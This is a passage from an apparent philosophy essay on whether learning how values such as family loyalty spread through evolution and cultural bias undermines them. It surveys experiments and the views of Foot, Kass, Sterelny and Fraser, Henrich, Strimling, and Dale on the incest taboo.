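| 1 | The brain activity usually goes with false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | The brain region is working normally | +0.75 |
| 2 | The brain region is working abnormally | −0.06 |
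| 3 | The process behind the belief is normal | +0.34 |
| 3 | The process behind the belief is abnormal | −0.17 |
| 4 | The brain system is doing what it evolved to do | +0.39 |
| 4 | The brain system has a defect | −0.45 |

The results for abnormal processes in the second and third experiments did not differ reliably from zero. In the fourth, whether the brain activity was common or rare made no detectable difference. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers excluded about as many people as they kept, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had read carefully. Including the people who failed did not change the main results.

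Participants tended to treat a scientific explanation of a belief as support for it if the explanation described a mind working properly. They did so in the second experiment even though the text stated that activity in the brain region had no connection with whether the belief was true. So they did not think that an explanation undermines a belief just because it is scientific.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle a value's authority by telling people its history and seeing whether they keep it. Explanations by cultural attraction describe minds that are working properly. If people responded to these explanations as they did to the ones about Michael, they would become more confident in a cognitively favored value after learning why it spread. But debunkers dispute the step from proper function to truth, and Plunkett and colleagues point out that it requires a substantial assumption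 about what evolution selects for. People who took that step without noticing would have kept the value because they misunderstood its history.

The fifth experiment suggests that people also judge such explanations by whether they like the result. Its 539 participants read about a discovery that traced either belief in God or atheism to normal or abnormal brain activity, and rated how much they would trust and support the research. Atheists were more skeptical when the discovery traced atheism to abnormal rather than normal activity, and the reverse was true for belief in God. Theists showed no reliable difference in either case.

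In the first experiment, moral beliefs were an exception. Participants did not think Michael should lose confidence in a moral belief, even when the brain activity usually went with false beliefs. This might mean people regard their moral beliefs as safe from debunking. But the 58 participants in that condition were split among three kinds of belief, so the finding rests on roughly 20 people. Those people may also have reasoned, sensibly, that they had better grounds for thinking it wrong to kill an innocent person than for trusting a textbook's claim about a brain region.

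These judgments fall well short of full reflection. The participants considered one new fact about a stranger and said how confident he should be that something is true. They did not have to compare one of their own values with the rest, or decide whether to keep living by it. The researchers also did not test explanations that appeal to evolution or wishful thinking. A study of reflective endorsement would have to tell people how one of their own values probably spread, explain why a properly working mind might come to hold it even if it were mistaken, give them the best objections to it, and ask them again some months later whether they endorse it.

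## The reply that shared values express a human nature worth respecting

People can endorse a value after careful thought and still live badly by following it. Some defenders of shared values therefore appeal to what human beings are rather than what they would endorse. Human children depend on adults for many years, so they need adults who will put them ahead of other children. On this view, family loyalty suits our minds because both are part of how humans live, and learning how it spread does not undermine its authority.

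According to this reply, shared values have evidential authority, so a debunker can ask how a value's fit with the mind bears on whether it is correct. The answer depends on the version of the reply.

### Foot on goodness and the human form of life

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot argued in her book *Natural Goodness* that we judge a person's character the same way we judge an owl's eyes. She explains the idea in Lewis's interview *Philippa Foot*. An owl that can't see in the dark has defective eyes, because owls hunt by night, but there is nothing wrong with a human who can't. A gull needs hearing good enough to pick out its own chick among thousands on a cliff, and a human doesn't. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* explains that this kind of goodness belongs only to living things, their parts and what they do, and that it depends on how an individual relates to its species' form of life.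 Foot thought that moral defects were defects of this same kind. Humans need courage as plants need strong roots, so a coward lacks something that human life requires.

What counts as flourishing also depends on the species. Surviving and reproducing may be enough for a plant, but Foot said a person who did both without any happiness would have a wretched life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) warns against reading her as claiming that virtue is whatever helps humans survive and reproduce. She regarded the inability to have children as a defect, but not the choice to have none. Because people act on their own ideas of what is good, human nature sets a standard for how we reason and does not directly determine what we should do. Foot thought, for example, that a farm boy from the Sudetenland chose rationally when he accepted execution rather than serve in the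 SS.

Foot's view implies that family loyalty is good if humans need it, however easy or hard it is to feel. A lioness that neglects her cubs has defective instincts, and a parent who feels nothing for his children may have a comparable defect. If so, the ease with which most parents feel loyal is a sign that their minds are working well, much as sharp hearing is a sign of a healthy gull.

This partly answers the debunker. If goodness depends on what humans need, natural selection and culture may well have responded to some of the relevant facts. Foot also has an answer to Street's example of intelligent lions. Such lions might need different virtues, and the fact that we would have valued different things as lions does not show that we are mistaken as humans.

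But we can still misjudge what humans need. On the encyclopedia's account, Foot did not think we could discover what makes a human life good through empirical research alone. We start from some conception of a good human life and then criticize it. The debunker can ask whether that conception would seem right to us even if it were wrong, since it comes from the same minds as the values we use it to defend.

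### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, opposed human cloning in his 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could fully justify the horror people feel at father-daughter incest or at eating human flesh, and whether failing to do so would make that horror suspect.

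Kass holds that repugnance is a way of recognizing that something is wrong. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how, and we trust them because we can check whether they are right. Kass needs a similar check on repugnance. Many Americans once felt repugnance at marriage between people of different races, and nothing in the feeling showed them that it was mistaken.

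Kass also gave reasons against cloning, including that it would confuse a child's identity and turn having children into a kind of manufacture. If these reasons are good, they count against cloning whether or not anyone feels disgusted, and the disgust was useful because it led people to look for them. If they are bad, only the disgust remains, and its reliability is what the debunker questions. Kass's appeal to repugnance therefore doesn't answer the debunker without an account of why repugnance would tend to be right.

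### Natural law and cultural selection

Philosophers in the natural-law tradition hold that what is good for people depends on human nature and that people can discover this good through reason. Thomas Aquinas listed inclinations to preserve one's life, to have and raise children, to know the truth and to live in society, and thought people recognize through reason that the objects of these inclinations are good.

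A natural-law theorist can combine this picture with cultural evolution. Norms that frustrate these goods make people miserable, so people evade the norms, rebel or leave. Communities whose norms serve the goods hold together longer, and their neighbors copy them. Norms that have lasted for many generations in many places will therefore tend to serve human goods, and so will tend to be correct. Unlike the tracking account that Street criticized, this argument does not require anyone to have detected a moral truth, because selection can favor correct norms without it. People are also more likely to keep a norm that fits the mind, because their inclinations support it.

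The argument gives us some reason to trust a norm that has lasted because it meets a need. But a norm can also last for centuries because it doesn't destroy the community that keeps it. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and many slaveholding societies prospered. Aquinas himself accepted that bad customs can corrupt people's moral judgment, and he cited Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with theft. Caesar was describing raids on other peoples, which may have benefited the raiders' own community.

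A global debunker will also question the list of goods. We think raising children is good partly because we are inclined to raise them, and selection would have given us that inclination whether or not it was good. So the reply works better against someone who accepts that these things are good and doubts only that a particular norm serves them.

### Sterelny and Fraser on cooperation

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend some of our moral thinking by proposing that moral facts are facts about cooperation. Some ways of living together make cooperation beneficial and stable, and others undermine it, whatever anyone thinks of them. On this account, a moral truth is a rule that belongs to a near-optimal set of norms. If people adopted such a set, cooperation would produce large gains, shared fairly enough that almost everyone had reason to keep cooperating. No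 single set is best for everyone, because groups differ in size, diversity and way of life.

Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways people come to accept such norms. Emotion makes some norms easy to notice. A child who shares sees that others are pleased and feels pleased too, so norms of sharing stand out. People in mixed societies can also see how neighbors with different norms fare, such as whether they help one another or spend their lives feuding. And in the past, groups whose norms kept the peace tended to do better than other groups.

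Sterelny and Fraser use emotion to link cognitive fit to correctness. They argue that biological and cultural selection long favored feelings that support cooperation, so good norms would probably forbid the behavior we find repugnant. Kass needed this kind of account, but it supports repugnance at cruelty much better than repugnance at sharing a meal with someone who has washed the dead.

The odds formula used earlier shows how much such a link could matter. When disgust alone made the purity norm common, its popularity didn't change the odds that it was correct. Suppose instead that a norm has a 60 percent chance of becoming common if it supports cooperation and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Someone who gave a norm a 30 percent chance of being correct should then raise that to about 56 percent on learning that the norm is common.

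This account also changes the dispute over whether moral truths help explain our moral beliefs. Street explained our ancestors' tendency to return favors by the benefits of cooperation, without mentioning evaluative truths. If moral truths are truths about cooperation, her explanation already includes them. Sterelny and Fraser add that if the facts had been different, our beliefs would have been too. They conjecture that if people could have cooperated only by supporting cruel punishments, we would think differently about cruelty. They hold that people came to accept the rule against cruelty partly because it is true, and that this helps explain why nobody still stages public executions as entertainment.

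Proponents of this reply compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy. Ancient people were badly wrong about what the stars and planets are, yet they used the sky to navigate and keep track of the seasons, and they would have noticed if day length had stopped matching the seasons. Beliefs about witches were different. Burning witches did not save the crops, and even if the persecution brought the survivors closer together, any other story about why the victims were dangerous would have done the same.

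A taboo can fall between these cases. Some Amazonian communities forbid pregnant women to eat predatory fish, which do contain high levels of toxins. The taboo protects the women, but Sterelny and Fraser suggest that it would be more impressive if people could also recognize the toxin in other foods and avoid it. The imagined purity norm does worse by this standard, because the villagers apply it even when there is no infection.

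Sterelny and Fraser call their vindication partial because norms respond to facts about cooperation but also mark who belongs to a group, help people coordinate and serve the interests of elites. If everyone in a community expects men and women to avoid each other, someone who ignores the rule seems strange and unpredictable, so people have reason to conform even if the rule makes cooperation harder. Sterelny and Fraser also say that moral thinking often comes with "crackpot notions of purity and health".

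Sterelny and Fraser don't claim to have shown that moral facts have authority over everyone. They think that moral facts move us only because of what human personalities are like, and that moral authority, if it exists, is a commitment that we don't recalculate case by case. This won't satisfy a realist who wants values that bind people whatever they care about. A global debunker can also object that we approve of cooperation only because we evolved to. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that they are proposing an account of what moral thinking has been about all along, somewhat as chemists found out what water is. That would explain how people could have come to know moral facts, but it wouldn't show that we should care about those facts.

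### Common traits, cruelty and outsiders

A trait that most humans have need not be a good one. Foot replies that her claims were never about what most humans are like. She points out that we say "humans have thirty-two teeth", although many people have lost some. We mean that humans should have thirty-two teeth, so someone with missing teeth has a defect even if many others do too. An unusual trait need not be a defect. For example, a blue tit without the blue patch on its head can live just as well as the others.

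The reply protects Foot's theory but does little for anyone who wants to argue from a value's popularity. If what is typical does not settle what is good, then family loyalty is not shown to be good just because it comes easily to most people. Someone defending family loyalty has to show that humans need it. This is the biggest problem for Kass, because much of his evidence is that repugnance is widespread.

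Human nature also seems to favor some of the worst things people do. People readily favor their own group, and some enjoy watching an enemy suffer. Foot held that anyone who torments children for fun has a defect of the will, in any culture and at any time. She would presumably deny that the impulse to do so sets a standard for human life. Her view is plausible for someone who is cruel to children in his own community, because children can't grow up without protection. It is harder to show that a raider who loves his own children but is cruel to his enemies' children lacks something that human life requires. Foot admitted that wicked people can be happy in some sense, and that she had not worked out how virtue and happiness are related.

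The problem is just as serious for Sterelny and Fraser, who write about norms that support stable cooperation within a group. A rule that requires every man to join the raid and forbids him to keep more than his share could help a band of raiders cooperate and prosper for generations. Sterelny and Fraser could answer that good norms must give nearly everyone a reason to go along with them, and that the people whose villages burn have no reason to go along with this one. Trade would also often leave both sides better off than raiding. But they would then be counting the victims among the people whose cooperation matters. To decide how large the group should be, we need a judgment that goes beyond the facts about how it cooperates, and the debunker can ask where that judgment came from.

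### Whether there is a human nature to respect

Some philosophers of biology doubt that humans have a nature in the sense these views seem to need. In his 1986 paper *On Human Nature*, David Hull argued that a species is a lineage. A person belongs to the human species by descent, and no particular trait is necessary or sufficient for membership. Variation is normal in a species, and traits that nearly all its members share today may disappear later. Hull thought that universal traits were too temporary and accidental to ground human rights.

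In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), Edouard Machery defended a less demanding notion of human nature, which he defined as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. Walking upright counts, but the universal belief that water is wet does not, because people learn it from experience. The definition does not set a standard for how humans ought to be, so lacking a typical trait does not make someone a defective human. Even a universal value might not be part of human nature if people learned it from one another, though the tendencies that made it easy to learn might be.

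Foot's defenders reply that biologists like Hull and philosophers like Foot use different concepts. *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* explains that "species" and "life form" in her work are everyday concepts rather than evolutionary ones. Foot's student Michael Thompson argued that we need such concepts even to describe what an animal is doing. When an animal swallows something, we can call this eating only if we have some idea of what normally nourishes animals of its kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders add that biologists rely on the same kind of judgment. Critics such as Jay Odenbaugh and Tim Lewens doubt that the framework fits modern biology.

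The reply seems to show that evolutionary theory alone does not refute Foot. But the everyday concept is clearest where people already agree. Nobody disputes that humans need food, whereas the villagers and their critics could agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether a good human life includes purity. Sterelny and Fraser's argument depends less on this debate, because they can ask how cooperation works in a particular group without assuming that all humans share an essence.

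### How much norm psychology varies

If people in different societies react differently to the same acts, it is also unclear whose reactions express human nature. Davies, in *The Diversity of Norm Psychologies*, reviews evidence of such differences, much of it from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A norm psychology is the set of mental mechanisms people use to learn and follow norms.

In one study, people in 50 countries imagined riding in a car with a close friend who hits a pedestrian while driving at least 35 miles per hour where the limit is 20. There are no other witnesses, and the friend's lawyer says that if the passenger testifies that he was driving at 20, it may save him from serious consequences. Well over 90 percent of participants in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would refuse to lie for him, compared with about a third in South Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

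To study how much intentions matter, other researchers asked participants in ten societies to compare someone who deliberately stole another person's belongings with someone who took them by accident. Participants in the United States and Ukraine judged the thief much more harshly. Those in Fiji, Namibia, Tanzania and New Ireland, an island in Papua New Guinea, made no distinction between the two. Davies reports broadly similar results for killing and assault, even after the researchers accounted for differences in education.

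The evidence on punishment comes from a game in which four strangers each receive $20 and decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters increase the fund by half and divide it equally. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from $80 to $120 and each player ends up with $30. If one player contributes nothing, the fund grows only from $60 to $90, so the others end up with $22.50 each while the free rider has $42.50. When students in some countries could pay to punish free riders, many did, and cooperation rose. When students in Eastern Europe and the Middle East played, free riders who had been punished often took revenge. They could not tell who had punished them, so they punished anyone who might have done it. In some versions, this cancelled the gains in cooperation.

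Henrich attributes these differences to how much a society depends on kinship. He argues that the Western Church weakened kin groups in parts of Europe between about 400 and 1200, and that people there came to apply norms more impartially and to feel guilt about bad intentions more than shame about bad results. Data on blood donation from 141 countries fit this pattern. People in places with weak family ties gave about 25 donations per 1,000 people a year, while those in places with the strongest ties gave almost none. But countries with weak ties varied widely, and Davies notes that only 43 percent of Italians in the friend study said they would refuse to lie, which fits Henrich's account poorly because the Church had great influence in Italy. The friend and theft studies also record what people say about imagined cases, which may differ from what they would do.

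These results do not refute Foot. When Lewis asked her about moral disagreement between cultures, she replied that virtues take different forms because people in different circumstances need different things. Where there are no courts, a person may need friends who will stand by him even when he is at fault. She also said that what a community regards as pollution helps determine what counts as cruel or disrespectful there. So it might be cruel to serve a villager food that someone had touched after washing the dead, even if nothing is wrong with the food. Sterelny and Fraser likewise expect the best norms to vary with a group's size and way of life. The participants may also share a capacity to learn norms and differ only in what they learned.

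This seems the best reply, but it leaves fewer questions we can settle by appealing to human nature. If refusing to lie for a friend and agreeing to lie can both be ways of living well as a human, we can't choose between them on that basis. Human nature may still support very general values, such as caring for children and not tormenting them, which people can share whether or not they would lie for a friend.

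Davies also thinks that partiality toward kin is deeply rooted for most people alive today, and that the demand for impartiality is strongest in societies with an unusual history. If he is right, family loyalty has a better claim than impartiality to be typical of humans, which reverses a common picture. Foot's argument about teeth implies that this does not make family loyalty the better value.

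### Buchanan and Powell on invalid norms

Some writers, whom we can call evolutionary conservatives, argue that because human nature and long experience shaped our norms, a norm that has survived centuries of cultural evolution probably does something useful, even if nobody knows what. They add that reformers who ignore this are likely to do harm.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue against this in *De-Moralization as Emancipation* (2017). They call a restriction imposed by an invalid moral norm a surplus moral constraint, because it limits people's liberty for no good reason. When people rightly stop treating something as a moral matter, they call the change proper de-moralization and count it as a form of moral progress. For example, many societies once condemned all lending at interest, but most people now think an ordinary loan wrongs nobody.

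Cultural evolution can keep an invalid norm in place for a long time, because people have reason to conform once they expect everyone else to, like the 45 villagers who privately thought the purity rule pointless. A norm may also outlast the conditions in which it was useful, or be useful only to those who enforce it, like the priests who charged for the cleansing rite. So a norm's survival may reflect a benefit to everyone or merely the fear of punishment.

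Buchanan and Powell also reject the pessimistic idea that evolution has left us stuck with such norms. People have already given up old prohibitions that once had strong feelings behind them. Buchanan and Powell also hold that hostility to outsiders depends on how threatened people feel. If so, a tendency that looked like a fixed part of human nature may have much less influence where people are safe.

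A conservative can reply that reformers have sometimes abolished a practice and discovered too late what it was for. This is a good reason to find out what a norm does, and perhaps to change it in one place before changing it everywhere. But it is no reason to keep a norm once reformers know that it mainly serves the people who enforce it. Buchanan and Powell's argument is also limited, because it does not identify which norms are invalid. A villager who calls the purity rule invalid still needs a moral view about what justifies restricting people's liberty.

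### Respecting a nature and working within its limits

Davies assumes that a law is acceptable only if it fits the psychology of the people who live under it. A defender of family loyalty might use this principle against a reformer who wants parents to do no more for their own children than for anyone else's. If most parents could not bring themselves to obey, the reform would fail, perhaps after much misery. That would be a strong objection to the reform, but it would not show that parents ought to favor their own children, because a human limitation can be something to work around, as when we use lamps because we can't see in the dark.

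We can separate the two claims by imagining that the limit disappears. Suppose a safe, cheap pill made people care equally about all children. If we objected to the reform only because parents could not comply, we would have no objection left. People who think human nature deserves respect would still object, because they think something valuable would be lost if no child was special to anyone. Now suppose another pill removed hostility toward outsiders. Few people would object to losing it, although it may be just as natural. Those who would refuse the first pill and take the second are judging which parts of human nature are good, and they can't base that judgment on naturalness, since both parts are natural.

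Limits on what people can do also vary and can change. Davies argues that if populations differ enough in their norm psychologies, a law that suits one may not suit another, and it may be hard to write a coherent set of laws for a country that contains several such populations. The experiments he reviews do not show how long the differences last. If they disappeared within a generation of moving to a new country, the problem for lawmakers would be modest. Davies thinks they often last longer, but that the answer varies from case to case. A reformer whose proposal fails today may therefore be able to try again under different conditions. But someone who thinks the proposal would destroy something valuable will oppose it more strongly as it becomes easier to carry out.

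## How much cognitive bias explains about which values prevail

Debunkers say that family loyalty is common because it suits the human mind, and so do many people who defend it as part of human nature. Both sides need this causal premise, but philosophers have seldom tested it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (Levy and Levy, 2020) quotes Kahane as holding that it matters only that some evolutionary explanation is likely to be true, and Vavova as calling any particular explanation replaceable. But rulers, practical benefits and good arguments can also spread values. If they account for most of a value's spread, its fit with the mind explains little about why people hold it.

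### Erasmus's rules of etiquette

In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), Shaun Nichols asked what makes some norms last, rather than where they come from. Psychologists have found that people recall information that arouses strong emotion better than other information, especially after a long time. Nichols reasoned that people would therefore remember rules against disgusting behavior longer than other rules, and so be more likely to enforce them and pass them on.

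Morin (2011), in *When does psychology drive culture?*, describes how Nichols tested this using *On Good Manners for Boys*, a sixteenth-century guide by Erasmus that went through 130 editions. Two groups of coders independently judged each rule in several representative sections. One group used a checklist to decide whether the forbidden behavior would arouse "core disgust", the features of disgust that are much the same across cultures. The other group said whether the rule still belonged to the etiquette they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting behavior had survived, and most of the others had not.

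Even when rules that fit a cognitive bias survive much more often than others, the bias can leave many of the surviving rules unexplained. Suppose, with invented figures, that a book contains 30 rules against disgusting behavior and 70 other rules, and that 25 of the disgust rules and 20 of the others survive. If the disgust rules had survived only as often as the others, about 9 of them would have lasted. Disgust would account for the other 16 or so, leaving about 29 of the 45 surviving rules in need of another explanation.

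The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose history of manners inspired the study, thought that manners became cleaner because Europeans came to find more things disgusting. Nichols holds that their disgust stayed the same, and that the rules it supported gradually replaced the others. If Elias is right, people who grow up with a rule against some behavior may come to find that behavior disgusting because of the rule. Modern coders would then tend to judge that the surviving rules forbid disgusting things, even if disgust did nothing to preserve those rules. The checklist reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

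Rules against disgusting behavior may also have lasted because they kept people healthy. Disgust is partly a response to signs of infection, so disgusting acts are more likely than others to spread disease. Parents or doctors who noticed this had a good reason to keep the rules. We therefore cannot tell whether people kept a rule because it was memorable or because it was useful by comparing disgusting and inoffensive behavior.

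Nichols's result is still good evidence that disgust can influence which rules last. It supports the debunker's account of norms like the imagined rule against eating with people who have handled a corpse. It has much less bearing on family loyalty, which depends on affection rather than disgust.

Morin thinks psychology influences some traditions more than others. He suggests that if someone had repeated the study a few years after Erasmus's book appeared, Erasmus's fame might have hidden any effect of disgust. He conjectures that universal features of the mind matter most when a tradition passes through many people, each of whom reaches only a few others.

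Children's games about imaginary contamination, such as "cooties", spread from child to child. In one study, only one of 45 people had first heard of cooties from someone who wasn't a child. If children belong to a group for six years, its whole membership changes in that time, so a game that has lasted sixty years could have died out about ten times. Children would have forgotten a dull game long ago. A school or a church, by contrast, can teach an unappealing idea to hundreds of people at once and repeat it the next year.

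If Morin is right, bias should explain more about values that parents teach at home, such as family loyalty, than about values that governments teach in schools, such as loyalty to the nation. His conjecture rests on a few cases, and he describes the psychology behind them as speculative.

### Arguments and changing opinions

Opinions on moral issues can change within decades. Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and his colleagues explain these changes with moral argument theory. They assume that nearly everyone takes arguments about harm, fairness and liberty seriously, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support its opposite.

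In the theory, "liberal" and "conservative" refer only to the kinds of argument that persuade a person. Liberals gradually move toward the position with the advantage. Conservatives are equally open to arguments on both sides, but once liberals have moved, conservatives hear more arguments for that position and start to move too. Let L and C be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position, and let q be the share of the population that is liberal. Let d be the chance that a person hears an argument in a given period, and s the chance that an argument changes the mind of someone open to it. Then the change in C over one period is

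d × s × q × (L − C).

Suppose that 60 percent of liberals and 50 percent of conservatives hold the position, half the population is liberal, and d × s is 0.1. Conservative support then rises by half a percentage point in that period. It would not change if liberals and conservatives supported the position equally.

A 2019 study by Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues tested the theory against 44 years of American polls. Positions with a larger argument advantage gained support faster, among both liberals and conservatives. The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, which also quotes Strimling's explanation of why some opinions changed faster than others. According to Strimling, opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly because the case for it rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and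 purity. Opinion on euthanasia changed slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

A theory that fits past polls may still fail to predict new ones. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published forecasts before the next round of a national survey and could check 60 of them in 2021. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 percent of the items, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But their forecasts explained only 13 percent of the variation in how much opinions changed, and did no better than extending past trends. The pandemic had forced the survey online, and the response rate had fallen from 60 to 17 percent. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers left out 14 items connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. The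 forecasts then explained 39 percent of the variation and predicted better than past trends did.

In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States how well various arguments applied to each side of an issue, and compared the answers with changes in opinion in international surveys. The correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40 percent of the variation among issues, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 69 percent.

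The table gives some of their results. Argument advantage could range from −1 to 1. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of supporting the position (supporters divided by opponents) changed each decade, so a figure above 1 means support grew.

| Position | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |
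| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.43 |
| Parents should do their best for their children even at their own expense | −0.08 | × 1.17 |
| People must love and respect their parents whatever their faults | −0.15 | × 0.93 |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | −0.28 | × 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.68 |

Strimling and colleagues call immigrants' rights a clear failure of the theory's predictions, and suggest that people may have been reacting to rising immigration. Opinion on beating children also moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. On the two family loyalty items, opinion moved in opposite directions, though the balance of arguments was slightly against both. The theory therefore explains little about family loyalty, perhaps because neither side has much of an argument advantage.

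An argument advantage is a content bias, but debunkers need a bias that has nothing to do with truth. People might accept arguments about harm because harm is easy to imagine and feel, whether or not the arguments are good, or because harm really is a reason against an act. We can't use the model to decide between these explanations, because it represents how persuasive an argument is but not whether it is sound.

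Other studies narrow the possibilities a little. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found that liberals and conservatives largely agree about which concerns apply to which opinions, so people are not simply crediting their own side with the most appealing arguments. In an experiment reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Strimling summarizes the results as showing that arguments about care and fairness can move both camps, while conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results. These findings support the theory's assumptions about which arguments persuade people, but not the further claim that the persuasive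 arguments are good ones.

The evidence on opinions also seems to conflict with the evidence on manners. Disgust apparently helped rules of etiquette survive, but positions that rest on purity, authority and loyalty have tended to lose support. One explanation is that people seldom debate table manners, so memory may largely decide which of those rules last. They do debate sexual morality, and a norm that depends on disgust may fare badly in argument even if it is easy to remember. Strimling told Nautilus, in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?*, that arguments can move public opinion only if people are discussing the question. This suggests that purity norms would be safest where nobody questions them.

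### Levy and Levy against Dale

Levy and Levy doubt that natural selection explains as much of the content of our moral beliefs as Street claims. Attitudes to slavery, women's standing and gay rights have changed greatly within a few centuries or even decades, which is much too fast for biological evolution to explain. They also suspect Street of choosing convenient examples. Many people think that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, though neither belief has an obvious evolutionary advantage. Few people think that a man may kill his stepchildren, though that belief might have helped men leave more descendants.

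Street also appeals to kin selection, the process by which a tendency to help relatives can spread because relatives share genes. Biologists summarize it in Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favors helping a relative when

r × B − C > 0,

where r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success. A parent and child have an r of one half. If helping would cost the parent 10 units and benefit the child by 15, the result is −2.5, and selection opposes the help. Kin selection therefore doesn't always favor family loyalty. Levy and Levy add that such models explain only behavior. They don't explain why anyone would believe that parents ought to help their children.

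Their other main objection is that norms vary too much. Nearly every society prohibits some kinds of harm, but some allow people to harm outsiders, and others allow them to harm women or disabled people within the group. If all societies share only a vague rule against indiscriminate harm, intelligent people could have worked that out for themselves, just as people everywhere might learn to cover their heads in the sun.

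Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, thinks these objections damage Street's account but not a weaker one, the innate biases model, which he takes from Chandra Sripada. The model holds that evolution gave people a general capacity to learn norms, along with biases that make them more likely to adopt some norms than others. For example, Street thinks we evolved to feel that a favor calls for something in return. Dale thinks that we may have evolved only to feel warmly toward people who help us, and that culture turns this feeling into a rule.

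Dale therefore expects to find norms on the same subjects nearly everywhere, but with different details. He cites a study of food taboos in 78 cultures, which found that taboos on meat were by far the most common. All rotting food is disgusting, so disgust at rot can't explain why people single out meat. He suggests that people evolved a special wariness of meat because it is especially likely to carry infection. Many Aboriginal cultures in Australia forbid a man to be alone with his mother-in-law, but Dale sees no reason to attribute this taboo to an innate bias, because it is common only among related cultures.

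Dale has a reasonable answer to the comparison with covering one's head. Harming people often benefits the person who does it, at least in the short term, so we can't assume that everyone would see the point of a rule against it. But a group might learn from experience that it does better with such a rule. Dale himself mentions that every known culture uses fire, though nobody thinks we have an instinct for using it. Finding a norm everywhere is some evidence of an innate bias, but the evidence is much stronger when we can also rule out learning.

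Even if the model is correct, it supports the debunking argument less than Street's account would. Dale concludes that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent, but not completely. His cases of incest, harm and meat make this plausible for some beliefs, but hardly establish it for most.

The biases also explain which subjects have norms better than they explain what those norms require. If one society forbids pork and another forbids beef, a shared wariness of meat helps explain why both have a rule about meat, but not why a particular person thinks eating pork is wrong. Likewise, Dale suggests that people may have a bias against harming members of their own group, and that culture determines who counts as a member. People who accept slavery and people who condemn it could then share this bias. The bias would not explain the belief that slavery is wrong,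 so it could not debunk that belief.

Some of Levy and Levy's objections also matter less to a debunker who relies on cultural attraction. Attraction can change a norm much faster than natural selection can, so rapid moral change does not count against this explanation. Variation in norms is still a problem, because people with similar minds should favor similar versions of a norm unless something else makes those versions differ.

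### From aversion to taboo

The taboo on sibling incest should be one of the easiest norms to explain by an innate bias. Inbreeding harms offspring, and nearly every society forbids sex between siblings. Edvard Westermarck proposed that people develop a sexual aversion to those they grow up with, and that this aversion gave rise to the taboo.

The evidence for sexual aversion between people raised together comes partly from Israeli communal villages, where unrelated children who grew up together rarely married. In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples, unless the husband was at least nine years older.

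Cofnas argues that even if the aversion is real, it does not explain the taboo. Bernard Williams raised one difficulty, known as the representation problem. If the aversion had simply become a rule, the rule would be about childhood companions, not siblings. Neven Sesardić replied that people may experience the aversion as a feeling about brothers and sisters, because those are more natural categories than "person I grew up with". Cofnas answers that these categories may seem natural only because we already have norms about how brothers and sisters should treat each other.

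Wolf raised the other difficulty, the moralization problem. My aversion to sex with my sister gives me no obvious reason to care whether a stranger has sex with his. Westermarck thought that the idea of other people's incest disgusts us, and that we condemn what disgusts us. But experiments on incidental disgust give this explanation little support. In a well-known one, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust at the word "often" or "take", then had them read about a student who chose topics for discussion. People rated his behavior as more wrong if the description contained their word. Cofnas doubts that they really considered it immoral.

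Both problems arise for family loyalty. Growing up with a child makes us feel close to her even if she is unrelated, while we may owe more to a cousin we have hardly met. A mother who wants the best for her own children might prefer that other parents favor her children over theirs, so her desire does not lead directly to a rule that all parents should favor their own. Many societies, including those of all nomadic foragers, have norms against some kinds of favoritism toward relatives. So a strong and common desire can lead people to restrict a behavior instead of requiring it.

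A different explanation of the incest taboo avoids both problems. If people noticed that the children of siblings were often unhealthy, they would have had a reason to forbid sex between siblings in particular, and to forbid it to everyone. But this explanation is much less useful to a debunker, because it makes the taboo a response to a real danger.

Dale's model suggests that the aversion might still have helped the taboo survive, even without creating it. Someone may have proposed the taboo for reasons of health, or to form alliances by marrying children into other families. People who already felt no desire for their siblings would have found the rule easy to accept and keep. This seems the most defensible version of the causal premise, and it fits the etiquette study, which examined how long rules lasted rather than where they came from. The debunker then also has to consider why someone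 proposed the rule, since the reason might have been a good one.

### Power and the people who make the rules

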